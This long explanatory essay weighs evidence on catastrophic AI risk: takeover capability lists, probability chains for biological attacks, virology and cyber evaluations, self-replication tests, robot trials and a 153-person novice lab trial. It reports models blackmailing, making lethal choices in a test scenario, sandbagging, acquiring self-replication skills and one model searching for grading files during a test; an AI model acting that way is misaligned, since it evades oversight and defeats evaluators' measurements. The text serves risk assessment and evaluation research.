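In 2024 Baum found that LLMs fell far short of the capabilities a takeover might require, and he judged the probability of takeover (P_T) to be low, perhaps very low. He did not put it at zero because the models might have undiscovered abilities, might be hiding some, or might need less than his list of capabilities suggests. His assessment covered models of GPT-4's generation, so it is now out of date.

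Baum thought strategizing was arguably the most important ability, and he judged LLMs poor at it. GPT-4 struggled even to write sentences that still made sense with the words in reverse order. That evidence is obsolete now that OpenAI's Astra does well on ARC Prize's unfamiliar puzzles. But those puzzles don't include opponents who organise to stop the player, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) still lists long-term autonomous planning among the things AI would have to get much better at before people could lose control, along with hiding actions, evading oversight, reaching real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Axios bases its view that AI hasn't reached that point yet on the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which drew on evidence from before Astra.

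Baum objected that people were using LLMs as tools in cyber operations, whereas a takeover needs a system that can carry out such operations by itself. OpenAI's "Critical" rating for Astra implies that it can at least break into computer systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI made this assessment itself, but companies have little reason to exaggerate a danger that obliges them to restrict their product.

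Social manipulation was already one of language models' stronger abilities in 2024. Baum cited a model that got a worker to solve a CAPTCHA by claiming to have a vision impairment. The later cases of blackmail and chatbot-induced delusion also show influence over individuals. Directing many people towards a goal for months, while others try to interfere, is much harder.

For intelligence amplification, Baum described experiments in which models generated practice problems and improved by training on them, but only in narrow fields. Developers now routinely use a similar method, rewarding models for correct answers in mathematics and code. He would have been much more worried if existing LLMs were doing most of the research behind new ones. Models that can complete long programming tasks can do part of that research, so the quantity to measure is their share of it.

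In 2024, language models helped human scientists with technology research but sometimes made up scientific claims. Meta withdrew its Galactica model after three days for doing this. The safeguards that developers added in 2025 suggest that models have become much more useful to people, but to meet Baum's criterion, an AI would have to lead the development of a new technology itself.

Baum doubted that language models were economically productive because they fabricated answers and planned poorly, and because the companies were losing money. Models have since become much better at paid work such as repairing software. An economy without people would also need machines for physical work, and general-purpose AI still could not do useful robotic work when the 2026 safety report came out.

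The evidence on dangerous goals is the hardest to interpret. In 2024 Baum reasoned that a model with no understanding of the world might not have the goal of taking it over, and would probably be unable to do so anyway. Models have since made lethal choices in an artificial scenario created by Anthropic, but we don't know how often they would do so in a real situation.

Baum's low estimate can no longer be treated as a finding about current models, because two of the gaps it depended on, in planning and hacking, have narrowed considerably. That doesn't mean the probability of a takeover is high. Baum never said how much of each ability would be enough for a takeover, so his list can show only the direction of change. He did propose monitoring all seven abilities for warning signs, and he suspected that LLMs might contribute most to the risk as components of larger systems, which is how people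 now use them.

### Fewer deaths, fewer requirements

Most of these requirements don't apply to a smaller catastrophe. An AI involved in an attack that kills 5,000 people doesn't have to survive without maintainers, because the power stays on. If a person wants to carry out the attack, that person supplies the goal and does the physical work, so the AI only has to be useful enough and has nobody to deceive except perhaps its developer. Proof that no AI could run a power grid alone would be strong evidence against extinction but almost no evidence against 5,000 deaths. RAND's nuclear scenario also stops short of extinction, yet Vermeer calls the result cataclysmic.

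In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) argue that judging whether an AI system is useful enough requires looking at the whole chain of steps between a person and a biological attack. In their version of the chain, someone forms a harmful intention, develops it into an idea, turns the idea into biological data and then into a live agent, cultures and tests the agent, and releases it. Information mostly helps with the early steps. A person with excellent instructions but no laboratory skill or materials can still fail at the later ones. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access.

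The paper concluded that LLMs posed no immediate biological risk, largely because the studies of 2023 and 2024 had found no statistically significant advantage over an internet search. Those studies were small and tested old models, so that conclusion is out of date, and later trials with novices are better evidence. The paper's point about the chain doesn't depend on which model is tested. It also found no study that had measured how better information affects the later steps.

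### A chain with numbers

Suppose a group has to plan an attack, acquire materials, produce the weapon and release it. The probabilities below are invented. Each is the chance that the group completes a step, given that it has completed any earlier ones.

| Step | No model | Model helps with planning | Model helps with production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Acquisition | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
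| Production | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Release | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Whole chain | 0.27% | 0.30% | 1.35% |

Near-perfect planning advice barely changes the chance of success, because planning was already easy. Help with production makes success five times as likely. Peppin and colleagues have this situation in mind when they say that information was already available on the internet.

Help with an easy step can raise the chance of success even when a harder step remains. If planning had started at 0.30 and the model had raised it to 0.90, the chance of success would have tripled, even with production stuck at 0.05. Multiplying the chance of completing one step multiplies the overall chance by the same factor. The exception is when the group cannot complete some other step at all, because the overall chance then stays at zero. Three times a tiny probability may still be tiny, and whether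 the increase matters depends on how many groups try. A model could raise that number too, by making an attack look feasible to people who would otherwise never have started.

A model may also help with several steps at once. If it doubled the chance of success at each of three steps, acquisition, production and release, the chance of completing the whole chain would rise eightfold, from 0.27% to about 2.2%. A researcher who tested only one of those steps would find a doubling.

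### When the steps are not separate

Multiplying the average chances of success at each step underestimates the overall chance when the same trait helps with more than one step. Suppose one group in ten is skilled and has an 80% chance at production and again at release, while every other group has a 1% chance at each. The average chance at each step is 8.9%, and multiplying the two gives about 0.8%. The true figure is 6.4%, about eight times as high, because nearly all the groups that succeed at production are skilled and will probably succeed at release too.

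Some of Baum's characteristics make others easier to achieve. Social manipulation makes hacking easier, and money can pay for research. Multiplying a small probability for each ability, as if they were independent, may therefore greatly underestimate the chance that an AI has them all. The Observatory's objection to RAND has the same basis, since an AI that gained control would find many of the later steps easier.

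When a group has more than one way to get a weapon, improving one of them raises its overall chance of success by a smaller proportion. Suppose the group has a 5% chance of producing the weapon itself and a 10% chance of getting it from somebody else. If the two routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.95 × 0.90), or 14.5%. If a model doubles the group's chance of producing the weapon to 10%, the overall chance rises to 19%, an increase of about a third. Safeguards that block only one route are likewise less effective, because the group can still use the other.

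A group may also be able to try again. With a 5% chance of success per attempt, twenty independent attempts give a 64% chance of at least one success. So a model that helped people make more attempts, or keep going after they failed, could matter a great deal even if it didn't change the chance of success on any single attempt. A test that gives each participant one attempt would not measure this effect.

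## What do tests of the models show?

Most tests of dangerous capabilities cover only one of the steps needed to cause harm. A developer, government institute or outside firm gives a model a task, such as explaining why an experiment failed or breaking into a practice network, and counts how often the model succeeds without a person's help. These tests are much cheaper and quicker than trials with human participants, so evaluators can repeat them for each new model.

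### Biology on paper

The non-profit SecureBio developed the Virology Capabilities Test to measure practical knowledge of laboratory work with viruses, mainly how to troubleshoot experiments. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, published in May 2026, the test has 322 questions. Three dozen leading experts each answered some of the questions and averaged 22%. The latest models scored between 55% and 61%, about as well as teams of top virologists. Novices who answered with a model's help scored only 28%, so they missed many questions that the models could answer correctly on their own.

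A revised version from July 2026 has 279 questions, 107 of which don't need images. Reflection AI gave those 107 to its own model, Beam, and to 12 other open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports scores of 56.4% for the best of these models, 52% for Beam and 21.1% for human experts. So withholding the strongest commercial models would not keep this knowledge from the public.

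Luck can't explain these scores, because each question in the revised version lists four to ten statements and a model gets credit only for picking exactly the correct ones. A blind guess would succeed about once in 16 tries with four statements and once in 1,024 with ten. But the same rule makes the gap between models and people look larger than it is. If an expert judges each of seven statements correctly 80% of the time, independently, the expert will get the whole question right only 21% of the time. A model that judges each statement correctly 92% of the time will score 56%. This model makes fewer than half as many mistakes as the expert, which is a big lead, but an expert who scores 21% still knows a lot of virology.

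The virology test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. A newer test has 100 questions about laboratory work with human pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential use as weapons. All 13 models tested scored between 48.3% and 61%. SecureBio says a score of 31% beats the median expert, even though the experts answered questions in their own fields.

A written test leaves most of the work untested. *Beam Model Technical Report* notes that the virology test doesn't measure whether a model would agree to help with something harmful, whether anyone could carry out its advice in a laboratory, or whether the advice would improve a person's results. A test question also gives the model a clear description of the problem. In a laboratory, someone has to notice the problem, realise that it matters and describe it, and a novice may do none of these. Even correct advice may be useless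 to someone who has never practised measuring out tiny volumes of liquid without contaminating them.

Some tests require a model to produce a design instead of an answer. In one, models with access to software tools had to divide ten DNA sequences into pieces that a laboratory could later join. Three of the 13 models passed every attempt they completed, and Beam passed 23 of 28. In a harder companion test, the designs also had to get past the safety screening of DNA orders. The best model averaged 46.2%. Beam averaged 27.9%, but 51.6% when only the best of its three attempts at each sequence counted. A real attacker could try three times, but would need a way to tell which attempt was best. Nobody ordered or assembled any DNA, so these scores apply only to work on a computer.

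Another approach is to let a model run simulated experiments, as *TwinLab-Bench* (2026) does with imitations of real laboratories. As a control, the researchers gave two models no experiments to run on 33 tasks in which the model had to obtain the decisive data itself, and neither passed any. With the normal allowance of experiments, one of the two passed six, and at least one of the models in the study passed 28. The models were therefore not just recalling answers from their training. But a language model also simulates the laboratory, so the simulation can be trusted only as far as it relies on real measurements. When a language model made up a metabolic curve by itself in a pilot, the curve was about 20 times slower than the real record.

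### Breaking into computers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested models' ability to attack computer systems since 2023. Many of its tests are puzzles in which a model must find and exploit a single weakness. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles. No model could solve any of them before April 2025.

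A real attack requires many such steps in a row. AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. GPT-5.5 had earlier finished in two of ten, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

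Ten attempts are too few to rank models of similar ability, because three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Whether a model can finish at all matters more than its rank, and that ability can appear suddenly. If every step has the same chance of success and one failure ends the attempt, a model that succeeds at 90% of steps will finish all 32 only about 3% of the time, while one that succeeds at 96% will finish about 27% of the time. A small improvement may therefore be enough to take a model from never finishing to finishing often, which is a good reason to count completed steps, as AISI does.

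A second simulation, "Cooling Tower", is closer to physical harm. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed it in April when it got stuck in the ordinary computer network. AISI warned that this failure didn't necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, and by May the newer version had completed the simulation in three of ten attempts.

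Finishing Cooling Tower is still a long way from injuring anyone. In both simulations the model starts with access to the network, meets no active defenders and faces no penalty for setting off alarms. In April, AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access. A real factory or water works also has staff who may notice a problem and intervene.

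Evidence on better-defended targets is more mixed. Astra's "Critical" rating, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) repeats, covers attacks on many well-protected systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an outside evaluation, found that Astra could consistently exploit serious flaws across a range of targets and could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but had no success against fully hardened targets. Both findings can be true because a well-protected system may not be fully hardened. To judge the risk of physical harm, we would need to know which description fits the control systems of hospitals, power grids and chemical plants, and we can't learn that by testing the model.

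### Copying itself

An AI would be harder to shut down if it could copy itself to other computers. AISI's RepliBench tests separate parts of this ability, including whether a model can extract its own weights from a controlled environment, install itself on a new system, and acquire money or computing power. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, success rates on its self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

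A model with an independent 60% chance of passing each of three stages would complete all three about 22% of the time, so the 60% figure does not mean that a model would escape in six attempts out of ten. AISI says that these abilities are improving "only in controlled, simplified environments", where no company is watching its servers for intruders.

The results come from the third quarter of 2025, before Mythos Preview and Astra, so they probably understate what the strongest models can do now. The first stage is also trivial for an open-weight model, because its weights are already public. The increase is evidence against the idea that models lack the basic skills for self-replication, but it doesn't show that a model would try to replicate or that its copies would survive for long.

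### Robots and laboratory equipment

Robot makers often use an LLM to decide what to do next and a second model to turn camera images and instructions into movements. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), from the company Andon Labs, tested only the LLM. It used a wheeled robot simple enough for the LLM to direct with commands such as "drive" and "rotate". The job was to deliver butter to someone in an office. Each model attempted the whole delivery five times, and also made five attempts at each of five smaller tasks within it, such as finding a package and noticing that a person had moved.

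Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest at controlling a robot, with 40%, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 with 37% and GPT-5 with 30%. Three people who controlled the same robot through a web page averaged 95% without knowing the tasks or the layout beforehand. No model ever detected that the person had moved. One model also drove the robot off the edge of some stairs while moving closer to photograph them as a warning.

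The top two models differed by one success in 30 runs, so their order means little. The gap between models and people is far too large to be chance. Individual scores can also mislead. Opus 4.1 passed the route-planning task in three of five runs, but Sharrock and colleagues attribute this to luck, because the robot drifted round a corner during repeated failures. In another task, Opus correctly suspected which bag held the butter but got lost while trying to check, and received no credit. These models are from 2025, so the results may not hold for current ones.

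Anthropic's robot trials show how quickly such results can go out of date. *Project Fetch* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an August 2025 trial in which eight employees without much robotics experience tried to program robot dogs to fetch a beach ball, four with Claude and four without. Anthropic had first tested Claude Opus 4.1 alone, and it got stuck trying to connect to the robot. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports a repeat of the experiment with Claude Opus 4.7 working alone, except that a researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved each command. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, the model averaged 9 minutes 35 seconds over three trials, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 minutes for the team without it.

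Opus 4.7 still couldn't fetch the ball. It moved the robot behind the ball but couldn't control the push well enough. Neither human team had managed to program that part, though a researcher with more robotics experience did. The teams were beginners with this robot, so the comparison also overstates the model's relative skill. Even so, connecting to unfamiliar equipment and reading its sensors matters more for mass harm than pushing a ball precisely, since many dangerous machines take little dexterity to operate.

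Tests in which models control laboratory equipment have given less consistent results. The survey *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes Coscientist, which connected GPT-4 to literature search and automated experiments, and ChemCrow, which planned and carried out selected chemical syntheses within an expert-designed workflow. The survey argues that evaluators should judge whether the instruments worked separately from whether the science is valid, since a machine can carry out every command and still produce a worthless result. *LabEvolver* (2026) reports that a language-model agent worked in a real laboratory, but the agent relied on skills and safety rules that people had written.

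Physical handling seems to be harder still. *Labference* (2026) tested two robot-control models on weighing, with 50 attempts each. The first chose the required weight in 20% of attempts and completed the task in 16%, so its main problem was choosing the weight. The second chose correctly in 18% but completed the task in only 8%, so it often failed at the handling as well.

Robotics may improve faster than we would expect from these numbers. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* describes 15 household challenges that their designer expected to take years. Within months, the company Physical Intelligence had completed 11 of them, including washing windows and spreading peanut butter. But Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, warn that a robot that performs a task well in a demonstration may be unreliable in ordinary use. Companies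 can choose which attempt to film, but people who depend on a robot need it to work nearly every time.

### Why a pass and a failure are different evidence

A model may fail a test because the evaluators didn't elicit its best performance. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a virology test whose instructions showed the answer format with a dollar sign. Some models copied the sign into their answers, and the scoring program would have treated those answers as missing, but the researchers caught the problem and removed the signs. The test also gave a model that refused to answer the same score as one that didn't know the answer.

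Evaluators sometimes limit a model on purpose. To compare models over time, AISI caps each of its shorter computer tasks at 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Without the cap, models solve so many of these tasks that AISI can't calculate how long a task they can handle. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens in its network simulations and expects that models would do better with more. It also tests for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. If a model can do that undetected, its failures are little evidence that it lacks an ability.

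A model may pass because the test was easier than the real task. For example, AISI's networks had no defenders. A model may also pass by finding the answers. During the DNA design tests, Beam searched its environment for files whose names suggested grading rules or expected answers. It found nothing useful, but if it had found and used an answer key, passing would not have shown that it could design DNA.

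Likelihood ratios measure how much each test result should change our minds. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a model can do some dangerous task in the real world. The table uses invented numbers for four kinds of test.

| Kind of test | Chance of passing if the model is capable | Chance of passing if it is not | Estimate after a pass | Estimate after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
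| Easy, good elicitation | 95% | 50% | 32% | 2% |
| Easy, poor elicitation | 60% | 30% | 33% | 13% |
| Harder than the real task | 40% | 1% | 91% | 13% |
| As hard as the real task, good elicitation | 90% | 2% | 92% | 2% |

An easy test is useful only when a model fails it. If a model can't answer questions about virology despite every effort to help it, it probably can't guide someone through making a virus. The failure is much less reassuring if the testers did a poor job of drawing out the model's abilities, in which case the estimated chance that it can give such guidance is 13% rather than 2%. Failing a test harder than the real task is weak evidence that a model is incapable, because a capable model will often fail it too.

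The written biology tests used to be reassuring because models failed them. Strong models, including open-weight ones, now pass, and the tests give little indication of which models are dangerous in practice. High scores also make it hard to tell models apart. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, the April version of Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing ways to exploit flaws. Many of the benchmarks first used to compare the two did not show the difference, because both models scored close to the maximum.

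### The case for harder tests

Some researchers think that evaluators have been making their tests harder in the wrong way. Evaluators first tested whether models knew biology. When models did, critics replied that anyone could look up the same facts, so evaluators wrote questions that people couldn't answer with a search engine. When models passed those, critics said that knowledge wasn't laboratory skill, so evaluators began testing troubleshooting. Each time models pass, critics can reasonably say the test was too easy. If models keep improving quickly, they may pass every existing test while the people in charge still find the evidence too weak to justify delaying a release or tightening security around a model's weights.

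The proposed remedy is to start with a test that both sides would accept and work backwards to something practical. For biology, this might be a large randomised trial in which people without laboratory training try to make a fairly harmless virus from start to finish. Half would have an AI model and half would have only the internet. Each participant might get $50,000, three months and a basic laboratory of the kind someone could set up in a garage. They would have to find the instructions, buy the equipment and learn the techniques themselves. Anyone who succeeded would receive a large payment. This would test every step, allow repeated attempts, and give participants a reason to get the best out of the model.

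It would also separate the model's contribution from other causes of success. If many people in both groups succeeded, that would be alarming, but restricting AI models would do little about it. If many more people succeeded with the model than without it, it would be hard to argue that the model only repeated what was already online.

Even this trial would leave room for dispute. A harmless virus may be easier to make than a dangerous one, so success wouldn't prove that the same people could make a weapon. Widespread failure would be quite reassuring about novices but much less so about people with some training, and plenty of people have worked in a laboratory for a month or two. Somebody would also have to decide beforehand whether a 5% success rate was frightening enough to act on or if it had to be 50%.

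Laboratory trials also take so long that they may describe models people have already stopped using. Hindustan Times reports that one trial with novices took six months to publish, and that four new leading models with better biological abilities came out in the meantime. Running cheap tests on every new model and expensive trials on a few would help, provided researchers checked whether the test scores predicted results in the laboratory.

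The most direct way to prove what AI adds to biological weapons work would be to make parts of a weapon, but according to Hindustan Times, that would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. A Microsoft team designed 76,000 altered DNA sequences on a computer to study weaknesses in the screening of DNA orders, but made none of them, after a warning that others might see this as pursuing bioweapons. Responsible researchers therefore cannot satisfy critics who will accept only a demonstration with a real weapon.

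Computer attacks are much easier to test realistically, because evaluators can build a network with proper defences and attack it without hurting anyone. AISI says its undefended simulations will soon be too easy to distinguish the strongest models, and it is developing ones with active monitoring and people or systems that respond to an intrusion. AISI has also had models search a staging copy of its research platform for security mistakes over two weeks, and fixed several real problems they found. For industrial equipment, a comparable test would use real controllers connected to a harmless load, such as a tank of water, with operators trying to keep it running. If a model repeatedly overcame those operators without help, critics could no longer say it had only beaten an undefended simulation.

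## Do models make dangerous physical work easier for people?

Only a trial with people can measure uplift directly. If researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without a model, the two groups should be alike in other respects, so the model probably caused any difference too large to be luck.

Early studies of uplift tested models that are now well out of date, and went no further than written plans. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a red-team exercise in which small groups played attackers and planned a biological attack with or without an LLM. RAND, which published the study, concluded that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk" of such an attack. OpenAI had people work alone and found at most a mild uplift from GPT-4. Critics objected to OpenAI's use of a correction that changed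 what counted as statistically significant. Walsh (2024) pointed out that both studies tested whether people could find information, not whether they could make anything.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far to measure uplift in a real laboratory. Earlier hands-on trials had ten participants or fewer. Between June and August 2025, the non-profit Active Site brought 153 people with little laboratory experience to a site in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject, so they were not a cross-section of the public.

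The trial randomly assigned 76 participants to a group that had only the internet and 77 to a group that also had LLMs. The second group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and newer ones as they came out. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so the trial measured how much help the models could give, which may be more than a member of the public could get from them.

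The organisers set five tasks with goals but no instructions. Participants had to work out which materials they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and they could try as often as they liked. Three tasks made up the core sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had submitted them.

Only four of the 77 people with LLMs completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

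The LLM group did somewhat better on partial measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. But that comparison excludes people who dropped out, and Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests. The LLM group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average, and more of its members reached each of the 22 tracked steps except finishing the DNA assembly.

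### What could a trial of this size have found?

Hong and colleagues planned for much higher success rates. From pilot simulations they expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the LLM group to complete the core sequence, and about 75 people per group would have been plenty to detect a gap that large. When success is rare, the same number of people can reveal only a huge effect. The usual approximation for the number needed in each group is

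n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

Here p₁ is the success rate without the model and p₂ the rate with it. The 1.96 comes from the customary 5% threshold for significance, and the 0.84 from wanting to detect a real effect four times in five. With p₁ = 0.066 and p₂ = 0.22,

n = 7.84 × 0.233 / 0.0237 ≈ 77.

A trial with about 76 people per group would reliably detect an effect only if the models more than tripled the success rate, from 6.6% to roughly 22%. Hong and colleagues tested only for an improvement, which lowers that threshold to about 20%, but they also used a stricter test suited to small counts, which raises it again. They calculated that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

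For several possible true success rates with an LLM, the table gives the chance that the trial would have found a significant benefit, using the approximation above, and the chance that at most four of the 77 people would have succeeded.

| True success rate with LLMs | Chance of a significant benefit | Chance of four or fewer successes |
|---|---|---|
| 6.6% (no effect) | 2.5% | 42% |
| 10% | 12% | 11% |
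| 13.2% (double) | 28% | 2% |
| 22% | 79% | 0.005% |
| 27% | 94% | 0.0001% |

"No significant difference" means that the data are compatible with no effect, but they may also be compatible with a worrying one. If the models had raised the success rate by about half, from 6.6% to 10%, the trial would have had a nearly 90% chance of missing the increase.

The same data are strong evidence against a very large effect. If 27% of people with LLMs could complete the sequence, the chance that four or fewer of the 77 would do so is about one in a million. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 12% of people would complete the sequence without LLMs and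 27% with them. The virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that there was probably not a large effect.

Hong and colleagues estimate the difference in success rates at −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −9.9 to 6.9. An uplift of more than about seven points is therefore hard to reconcile with the data. As a ratio, the interval is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62 times the internet group's success rate, because that rate is based on five people.

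The researchers also fitted a Bayesian model that pooled all five tasks and allowed for differences in skill between participants. From it, they estimated that an LLM makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that there is an 85.5% probability that LLMs help at all. The estimate for the three core tasks together was only 1.32, compared with about 2.9 (1.42 cubed) if the gains at each task multiplied. These figures make a modest benefit more likely than none. They carry less weight than a result from an analysis planned in advance, because the researchers chose this method after seeing that too few people had succeeded for the planned one to reveal much.

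### On paper, the gain was large

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology problems to solve at a computer. The study came from the AI company Scale AI and SecureBio, and most of its models were from the same generation as those in the laboratory trial. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions, some with LLMs and others with only the internet. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program, and most of them did one longer task, either with or without LLMs.

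Novices with LLMs did better than novices with only the internet on seven of the eight sets of problems. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with LLMs scored about 28%, novices with only the internet 5.1%, and experts 22%. On questions about human pathogens, the scores were 41.3%, 10.4% and 31%. Experts still did better than novices with LLMs in molecular biology. Zhang and colleagues give the overall gain as 4.16 times, but that is a ratio of odds. Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, or roughly three and a half times.

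The written study also has weaknesses. Ten people, mostly staff paid by the hour with no bonus for correct answers, wrote most of the answers. Zhang and colleagues mention this pay arrangement as a reason not to cheat, but it was also a reason not to spend hours digging through search results, which could have made the internet look less useful than it is.

People with LLMs did no better on a long virology design task, averaging 53.4% compared with 58.2% for people without them. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they had given every participant the key scientific paper. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result is shaky. If they are right about the paper's effect, much of the uplift on other problems came from finding the right information quickly, and someone with enough time might find it without a model.

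### Why did good answers not lead to good results?

The two studies used similar models and similar people but had very different results. Novices with LLMs beat the experts on written virology tests, but in the laboratory, novices with LLMs did no better than novices without them.

One common explanation is tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire by doing a thing and can't easily put into words, but the results of the laboratory trial only partly fit it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM, which fits, since a video can show how to hold an instrument. But growing cells was supposed to be the task that depended most on tacit knowledge, and more than half the internet group managed it. LLMs also seemed to help most with that task. They brought no advantage in assembling DNA, which begins with work that a person can do entirely at a computer.

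In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, examined that task using the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the LLM group as requesting the right materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that the other 44 had failed at the bench. But many had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, only 29 of the 56 had a plan that could have worked in their final attempt. The success rate was 41% among those 29, compared with 21% among all 56. The 41% may overstate people's manual skill, since those who planned well were probably also more careful at the bench. Still, nearly half of the 56 had plans that would have failed however well they did the lab work, and the conversations show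 that the models often gave wrong advice.

Novices have trouble recognizing such bad advice. Joe Torres, who co-authored the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". An expert can reject a bad answer or ask a sharper question. During the laboratory trial, people with LLMs came to see the models as less helpful, while people without LLMs became more confident that a model would have helped.

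Some participants may also have used the models badly. They had four hours of training, and 40% of them never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have been the quickest way to get advice. Some of the novices in the written study had experience testing or prompting LLMs. But Hong and colleagues found that people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, so using the models more would probably not have been enough without also using them more skilfully.

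Time may also explain part of the gap. An LLM saves hours of searching, which matters more in a short test than in one lasting eight weeks. The LLM group requested its first materials for the DNA task sooner than the internet group, but requested the correct ones at a similar rate.

These explanations lead to different forecasts. If the main obstacle was a lack of manual skill, better models will help novices only slowly, perhaps through video or robots. If the main obstacle was wrong advice, the next generation of models could remove much of it, even if novices are no more skilled than before.

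### What is known about newer models?

Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. Rodriguez and colleagues report that these models no longer make several of the serious mistakes they found, and cope better with poorly written questions. This is a good reason to expect more uplift, but it only shows that the advice has improved, and people can still apply good advice incorrectly. Anthropic tested biologists with doctorates on written plans and found that they did better with its Mythos Preview model than with the internet alone, though graders judged none of the plans fully workable. Like RAND's early study, that trial is limited because nobody had to carry out a plan.

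Trained researchers, too, seem to get less help from AI with lab work. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that scientists use AI a lot but that it helps them less in the laboratory.

After the trial, Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to predict the results of a repeat. The median forecast was that 7% of the LLM group would complete the core sequence with 2026 models, rising to 11% in a 2030 repeat. Those forecasts may be too low, because the forecasters had just seen the models do worse than they expected, and they made their estimates before Rodriguez and colleagues showed how many failures began with bad advice.

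### A trial that would settle more

Repeating the trial with the same design and newer models would be worthwhile, but the result could easily be ambiguous again. By the formula, it would need about 320 people in each group to detect a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2% four times in five, and about 650 to detect a rise to the 11% that forecasters expect by 2030. A trial that could distinguish 7% from 6.6% would be too large to afford.

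A cheaper way to make the trial more sensitive is to raise the comparison group's success rate. If 20% of people succeeded without a model, about 80 per group would be enough to detect a doubling. The organisers could allow six months instead of eight weeks, or recruit people with some laboratory training. People with training are worth testing anyway, because they need less help than novices to become dangerous. In a piece published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's co-authors urges researchers to start piloting trials with experts, but warns that experts are harder to recruit and that success is harder to define when the work is new (METR, 2026).

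A better trial would therefore add people with some experience to the large novice trial that some researchers have proposed. It would still include a comparison group that uses only the internet, and still pay participants for succeeding. Researchers would randomise the novices and the experienced people separately, and everyone given LLMs would practise until they could use them well. If money allowed, another group would use mid-2025 models. People are getting better at using LLMs, and a trial that tested only new models couldn't separate that improvement from progress in the models.

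The main outcome should be completion of the whole sequence by a fixed date, with the furthest step each person reached as a second measure. The organisers would publish both in advance, along with the size of gap they would call large. Parry and colleagues have shown one way to do this. Their forecasters estimated a 0.3% probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. They said they would raise that to 0.7% if 25% of an LLM group succeeded and only 5% of an internet group did. Fewer than 50 people per group would be enough to detect a gap that large. The organisers should also keep every conversation and notebook, so that others can tell whether each failure came from bad advice or bad handling.

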